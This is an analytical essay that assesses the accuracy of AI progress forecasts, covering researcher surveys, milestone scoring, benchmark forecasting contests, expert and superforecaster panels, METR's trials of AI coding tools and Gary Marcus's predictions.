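People remember Moravec and Legg partly because their forecasts seem to be on track. In the mid-1990s Hugo de Garis, a researcher working in Japan, also reasoned from the growth of computing hardware and set out to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. His machine never produced a working brain, and few people now cite him as an extrapolator. Nobody seems to have collected and scored all such forecasts from the period, so the method's success rate is unknown.

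The extrapolators were also vague about how hardware would produce intelligence. Moravec expected learning to replace hand-written rules, but he was thinking of robots that would see and move. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy circuits from detailed brain scans. Neither described a system that would learn mainly by predicting text. Still, their approach rarely led them to call something impossible. Someone who expects more computing power to eventually solve a problem can be decades wrong about the date, but won't tell others to stop working on neural networks.

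Scaling could become a pet theory too. The term used to mean larger models and more data, but it now also covers reinforcement learning and longer computation on each answer. If any gain that uses more computing power counts in the theory's favour, almost nothing could count against it. But the forecasters have been readier to change their minds than most of the theorists were. Cotra moved her median by about ten years within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo pushed his dates back in 2025, then brought them forward again a few months later. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that companies would choose to keep over all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

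## How accurate are AI researchers' surveys about when machines will match people?

Famous forecasts such as Moravec's and Legg's are a biased sample. Collecting many forecasts, or asking a whole profession the same question, reduces this bias. Human-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived, so we can directly score only the forecasts whose dates have passed. But we can also check whether the answers are consistent, how they change, and how well the same people predicted smaller achievements.

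### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a list of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about these forecasts. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death. The data fit the second joke better, which is that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions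 that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts seemed to add nothing when forecasting dates, and that recent predictions might well share the flaws of the failed ones.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column recording how people arrived at their predictions. The entry "expert authority" in that column seems to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, while outsiders who relied on experts could be counted as experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were all in both groups.

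AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, cleaned the data, removing duplicates and survey results, and cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. It also sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong then charted how far in the future each group's predictions were. The table combines Armstrong's percentages with the medians in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
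|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The people most committed to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The groups are small, with only six futurists and six others since 2000. Commitment to AGI may have made people optimistic, but those who already expected it soon also had more reason to work on it.

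The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Short-range predictions fail first, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. At the start of 2010, two-thirds of the failed predictions would be ten-year ones and none would be thirty-year ones, even though the mix of predictions had never changed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses a similar example to argue that if the failed predictions have the same mix of time spans as the full set, recent predictions must differ from old ones.

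Even if forecasters really do favor saying that AI is twenty years away, this could be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and who learns nothing new as the years pass, will always say that AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the next twenty years.

The list also contains only people who chose to make a public prediction. When AI Impacts compared them with similar people in surveys, the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later. A similar gap may have existed in the early years. All six pre-1980 predictions on the list were for less than 30 years ahead, but the median answer in the 1972 survey of computer scientists was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since. That survey apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so its median is only approximate.

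### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, asking nearly identical questions each time. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it first approached people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2022, 738 of them answered. In 2023 it invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered.

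AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies.

The main question was when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task. Portfolio gives the four median answers as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042. Other sources differ slightly on the first two.

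The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years were the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from researchers forecasting an earlier date. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the wait shrank about as fast as time passed instead of staying constant.

Most of the shift in forecasts came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals, so some of the shift could reflect different people answering. But if most of it was real, the researchers revised their forecasts when they saw new evidence, which a person with a pet theory fails to do. It would also suggest that the 2022 forecast had little support, since about a year of news moved it by twelve years.

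Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be overrepresented among those who answer such surveys. However, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people. These researchers may well expect AI sooner than academics do, in which case the survey's forecast is later than the field's overall view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings. Good sampling can establish what researchers think without showing that their forecasts are accurate.

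### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be no later than the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But in every survey with figures for both, the forecast date for occupations was at least half a century later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
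|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and wording may explain part of it. "Every occupation" may make people think of priests or judges, jobs the public might want humans to do, even though the question is about what machines could do. It may also make them think of the hardest job they can imagine, while "every task" stays abstract. Even specialists can lose track of the definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe the HLMI question as being about machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts set.

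Taken literally, the 2023 medians imply that machines will do everything better than people from 2047, including AI research, but still won't be able to take over every job for another 69 years. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect the world to stay that normal for two generations, and suspects that they chose not to think about it very hard. This seems likely, because a researcher with a worked-out model of how AI would develop would notice that one event implies the other. We can't tell from the gap which date is closer to what the researchers would say after more thought.

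Smaller changes in wording matter too. AI Impacts asked some questions by giving a probability and asking for the year, and others by giving the year and asking for the probability. According to the organisers of the 2016 survey, quoted in Levermore (2023), people gave a median of 40 years when asked how soon HLMI would have a 50% chance, but a median of 30% when asked how likely it was within 40 years. Similarly, they gave an even chance of an AI-written top-forty song within ten years when asked for the date, but 27.5% when asked for the probability. The effect varied across the ten smaller milestones Levermore checked. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

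The same survey answers can produce different headline dates, depending on how analysts combine them. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose one researcher gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, another gives it a 50% chance within 100 years, and each thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year. The average of their 50% dates is 55 years away. If the analyst instead averages their probabilities that AI will have arrived by each year, the combined probability reaches 50% after 26 years.

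The dates are therefore uncertain by decades, regardless of how much the researchers know about AI. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022.

### Scoring 32 milestones

Researchers in the 2016 survey also forecast narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and these forecasts are the best available test of their accuracy. Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts for 32 of these tasks in February 2023. For each task, researchers had estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it was feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it tried. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but a feasible task could still take a year to achieve, so Levermore compared what laboratories had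 publicly achieved with the forecasts for five and a half years.

He judged that they had met ten milestones, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Some of these judgments were debatable, and he was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. Laboratories may also have been able to do things they hadn't announced.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Met by February 2023, according to Levermore |
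|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | Yes |
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 4 years | No |
| Win at the video game StarCraft | 5 years | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 years | No |
| Get high marks for a high-school essay | 7 years | No |
| Write good Python code | 10 years | Yes |
| Transcribe as well as people | 10 years | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 10 years | Yes |
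| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 years | No |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 50 years | No |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore used approximate probabilities. He gave a milestone a 10% chance of having been met if its 50% date was still in the future, and a 50% chance if that date had passed but the 90% date hadn't. This put 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one, the poker tournament, at 90%. Laboratories had met six of the 24, which added 0.81 each to the total, and the other 18 added 0.01 each. The seven at 50% added 0.25 each whether or not they had been met, and poker added 0.01. The total is 6.80, which divided by 32 gives 0.21.

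The researchers' Brier score of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. But that person would have needed to know the overall rate of progress in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for judging it about right. Levermore estimates that the rounding also made their score about 5–10% worse.

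To test whether the researchers had also judged the order of events correctly, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones and got a much worse score of 0.31. He did this only once, though, and the average over all possible shuffles, using his method of rounding, is about 0.27. The researchers still did better than that, so they knew something about which tasks would come first.

Levermore also tested whether faster or slower forecasts would have been more accurate. If the researchers had forecast every milestone to take two-thirds as long, their score would have been 0.29. If they had forecast every milestone to take 50% longer, it would have been 0.26 according to his summary, or 0.27 according to his detailed list. Applying the rounding he describes to the figures in his table gives only about 0.24 for the slower forecasts, so the evidence against them is weaker than he suggests.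 He concluded that the results should make people slightly more willing to trust the researchers' other dates, but that accuracy over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

The total was accurate, but the forecasts for individual milestones had large errors in both directions. Six of the ten milestones that laboratories met had a median forecast of ten years, so they came much sooner than predicted. Five of those six involved language or code, and the other was generating video from a photograph. Researchers had given eight milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by then, and laboratories missed four of them: three video-game challenges and folding laundry. Levermore likewise found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

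Many of the field's best-known successes by 2016 were in games, so researchers may have expected more success there. The respondents had published on machine learning, so few of them were probably defending symbolic AI. They expected too little of their own methods in language and too much in robotics, and loyalty to a single theory doesn't easily explain both errors.

The errors in the robotics forecasts matter for the main forecast because HLMI requires machines to do every task. Even if language models improve quickly, HLMI can't arrive until machines have learned the skill that takes them longest.

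By August 2026, ten years after the survey, the median date had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, so scoring the forecasts again would test them much better. The high-school essay milestone has almost certainly gone from unmet to met, since GPT-4 came out the month after Levermore's cut-off. Robots still struggled with ordinary housework in 2025, so the gap between language and robotics has probably widened.

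Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website, and to fine-tune a language model, by 2028. AI probably reached at least the website milestone early, given METR's results on long software tasks.

### Mathematics

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected two mathematical milestones to take the longest of the 32 they were asked about. Their median forecast was 35 years (2051) for the Putnam, a contest for university students in the United States and Canada, and 50 years (2066) for proving and generating top theorems. Even the dates by which they saw a 10% chance of success were 2031 for the Putnam and 2026 for the theorems.

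These forecasts now look far too late. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad nine years after the survey. The Putnam requires university mathematics, so success at the Olympiad doesn't guarantee success there. But both competitions consist of short problems that take ingenuity to solve, and it would be very surprising if AI systems took until 2051 to succeed at the Putnam.

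Unlike Moravec, the researchers expected machines to master hand-eye skills before proofs, estimating five and a half years for laundry and 35 years for the Putnam math competition. They may have thought that proofs require flashes of insight. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through insight from progress through "grind", meaning steady work and money, and argue that insight is much harder to predict. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example, and note that mathematicians seldom try to forecast when someone will solve a major problem.

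It is less clear whether AI has met the milestone on top theorems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in an announcement called "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that the announcement refers to future releases. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. By 7 October, mathematicians had had only a day to examine the collection, so those results remain unverified.

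A correct Lean proof doesn't settle the matter either, because it guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is new and important. The 2016 milestone also required the system to generate the theorems it proved, so it matters how large a part OpenAI's staff played in choosing the problems.

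Researchers disagree widely about future AI progress. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

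## Do AI experts forecast AI better than superforecasters or a trend line?

Surveys of AI researchers can't show whether other people would have forecast AI better. Since 2021, a few projects have asked both AI experts and generalists to forecast the same quantities for specific dates, some of which have now passed.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, began a contest to forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. He used forecasters from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities.

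The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that Steinhardt's group had compiled, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the best system reached about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. They also somewhat underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos, but overestimated progress at classifying images altered to fool the system.

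Timing made the error on MATH look worse. Google published Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. However, the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they were still off by about three years.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty its users could express, which may have made some of their ranges too narrow. But Steinhardt also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, whose software didn't have that limit. Even for 2026, they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3%.

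Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no recorded forecasts to check this against. He relied on two experiences. In 2021 he had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly optimistic, although he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was far too hard for AI.

The following year's results suggested the opposite. In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. For MMLU, he had given a 66% chance to a score lower than the actual one. Both results were well within the range he expected. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd and himself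 about level at the top, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

This ranking rests on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts. The two tournament groups' places are also provisional. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so he compared the groups' 2024 forecasts with what Metaculus users, as of August 2023, expected for 2024. The superforecasters had given the MMLU score only a 5% chance of exceeding a certain level, while Metaculus users gave it a 50% chance. Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that the score would exceed the level to which the AI experts had given 5%.

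Steinhardt suggests that the reversal occurred because experts who register forecasts may be better than average, and because people think harder about a written forecast than a casual remark. His own forecasts also show how technical knowledge can help. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%. While its forecasters could still revise, he pointed out that combining two existing systems should give about 74%. He had also listed the causes he expected to raise scores on MATH. Most of them did contribute, though he forgot that larger models usually get more training data. But experts sometimes know results that others don't. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

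### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a better test because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions under the same rules. It ran from June to October with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed, and could then revise their forecasts. By mid-2025, the Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

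Four of these outcomes concerned AI's performance on benchmarks. QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
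| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The domain experts did better on all four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of 38. If we treat each group's figures as a single forecast, the domain experts' Brier scores were better by about 0.24 on each of the four. They would lose that advantage by scoring 0.03 worse on each of the other 34.

Green technology questions probably reduced the domain experts' overall advantage over superforecasters. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the actual figure as 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts of the cost of hydrogen were also less accurate. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but this made them more accurate only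 on AI. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency among experts to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have done very badly on MATH, so the overall result doesn't establish that a simple rule beat the experts on AI. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend. The participants were more accurate than educated members of the public, who would have placed at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

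The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risks to trust. It didn't, because the more and less accurate forecasters gave similar probabilities of catastrophe by 2100. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on individual scores, which would hide a weak relationship between accuracy and views on risk. A forecaster can also be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether people will be able to control it, and none of the benchmark questions tested the latter.

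However, people's long-range views seem to correlate with their short-range forecasts. In the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI sooner also forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has surveyed the panel regularly since June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, so they aren't experts on how AI systems improve.

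The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. When the Institute compared the expert groups in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. If each discipline's theories drove its members' forecasts, economists and computer scientists should have disagreed more. Individual experts did disagree a great deal, but they did so within every profession.

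Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts. On questions about the speed of AI progress, they expected significantly less progress than the experts 26% of the time and more 4% of the time. By spring 2026 they had moved closer. LEAP asked people to rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among those who answered in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had more room to move because they started lower, but they were at least as willing to revise as the experts. They now expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050.

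The Institute first reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain progress will be moderate but thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid should answer 23%. The Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

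### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with events in October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had a reason to look for evidence that others had been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also scores his own five formal forecasts, counting three as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

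The table combines his figures with the panel's. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | LEAP experts | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
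| Time horizon | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Time horizon | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

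On FrontierMath, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to more or less solve the benchmark by the end of 2030.

Todd says AI had reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the hard problems. The two figures may come from different models or different sets of problems, since the benchmark's organisers change the problems regularly. A reader of the Institute's post noted that its hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 53% would mean solving eight. Todd's figure may also include easier problems. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

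Whichever figure is used, the panel underestimated progress, since 33% already equals the experts' forecast for 2030. But the measure is rough, because each of the 15 problems counts for almost seven percentage points. The same reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

Forecasters may have been most wrong about unsolved mathematics. Todd reports that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks the claim is probably right but says formal validation could take several years.

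Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. This rule is generous, because if it also applied to longer forecasts, someone who predicted an event within two years could claim success if it took six. Elon Musk, who said in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, would have until the end of 2027.

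### Which trend line?

Todd thinks his early forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve because he hadn't trusted the recent trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which proved too low because the faster rate continued.

Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line puts it at 6% after another six months and 10% after another eighteen. If the score instead keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 8% and 32% on those dates. Todd now thinks that progress on many benchmarks is closer to doubling, at least until scores get high. A forecaster who extends a trend must choose how much past data to use and what shape of curve to fit, and in AI these choices can change the forecast severalfold.

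In 2021 there was hardly any trend on MATH to extend. Steinhardt's group had found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and extending that pattern would have given a worse forecast than Hypermind's. A reader of his results suggested looking instead at how fast scores on other benchmarks had risen after their release. Scores on one benchmark, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. The reader admitted thinking of this only afterwards, and one well-chosen example doesn't show that the method would have worked in general.

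METR's time horizon offers a cleaner trend, but LEAP's experts followed it only in their short-term forecast. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the April 2026 survey began, so their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date for that was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have compared their two answers. The superforecasters' median was 2028, closer to the trend.

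One of the superforecasters used a trend line more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he expects self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Their share in the United States was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and doubling that every year gives his figures. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. This is a useful test because the trend line gives a lower forecast than the experts here.

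### The programmers who slowed down

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools found the opposite error. In *Measuring the Impact of Early 2025 AI*, 16 programmers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

METR separately asked economists and machine learning researchers, who expected AI to cut the programmers' task times by nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Even after doing the work, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach 2026).

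The economists and the machine learning researchers made almost the same error, so it is hard to blame either profession's theories. Both groups may have relied on how well AI did on self-contained problems, but these programmers were working on large projects they knew well. On such projects, an AI tool lacks much of what the programmers know, and they have to check what it writes.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group (METR 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

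METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true benefit is likely larger than it measured.

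An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5–25% depending on the programmer and the task. Its author deliberately leaned towards high values to see how much the missing cases might matter, and doesn't offer the estimates as best guesses. Even 25% is well short of what the experts had forecast for the weaker tools of early 2025. The experts can't claim, like Tetlock's, that they were right but early, because METR had asked them about one particular trial.

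### Do experts underrate capability and overrate effects?

The benchmark forecasts and the first METR trial suggest that experts underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its effects. The other results fit this pattern less well. Forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI at work and how much they would pay for it, which are effects of a kind. According to Todd, most of them also correctly expected no large changes in economic growth or employment by now. Some capability forecasts were also too high. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on altered images, as AI researchers had on folding laundry.

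How much people use AI can differ from how much it helps them. The programmers in the first trial thought AI made them faster when it made them slower, and people who think a tool speeds them up will keep using it and paying for it. Forecasts of revenue can therefore be too low even while forecasts of productivity are too high. This mismatch may be temporary, since the later trial suggests that the tools have improved.

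Nobody has properly tested whether the same experts underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its practical effects, because different experts forecast the benchmarks and METR's trial. LEAP asks the same people about both. Its median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if it followed its past trend. If employment grows by nearly 7%, the panel will have overestimated AI's effect on jobs despite having underestimated its test scores.

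## How have today's prominent theorists done?

Several well-known researchers have both said what they think intelligence is and predicted what AI would or wouldn't achieve. Their records are a more direct test of whether a theory helps or misleads a forecaster than the panels and tournaments, where most participants never stated a theory of intelligence. But people remember the boldest claims, so we can't tell from these cases how often theorists go wrong.

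### Gary Marcus and symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote his dissertation on children's errors such as "goed", and has argued for about 25 years that neural networks need symbols. He thinks networks are good at filling gaps between examples they have seen but unreliable on unfamiliar cases, whereas a symbolic rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y. He favours neurosymbolic systems, in which networks recognise patterns and symbolic methods do the reasoning.

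In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus suggested that deep learning might already be near the limits of scaling. He cited research in which larger models stopped improving on some measures of reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. He also described a late-2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1 at NetHack, a video game that generates a new dungeon each time. He and a colleague had also given GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation the person drank the mixture and died.

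He was wrong about reasoning, which improved greatly over the next four years, though he had hedged with "may" and "perhaps". He was closer on truthfulness. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, calls factual accuracy and trustworthiness the largest topic in AI research and says most scientists doubt that anyone will solve these problems soon.

In 2023 Jessica Taylor guessed that by 2025 a model might solve a word puzzle she had written, but would probably fail on a similar one that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that she judged this guess false and concluded that she had underestimated progress. One puzzle is little evidence, but it suggests that the models had learned more than the published answers. That counts against the objection that companies just train their models on whichever failures critics publish.

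Marcus was more definite about mathematics. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress there in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus was badly wrong if mathematicians confirm even a fair share of what OpenAI has claimed since September 2026.

Marcus's most careful forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and judges chosen by both men will decide. He would receive $2,000 for a charity if he wins and pay $20,000 if he loses, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break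 even.

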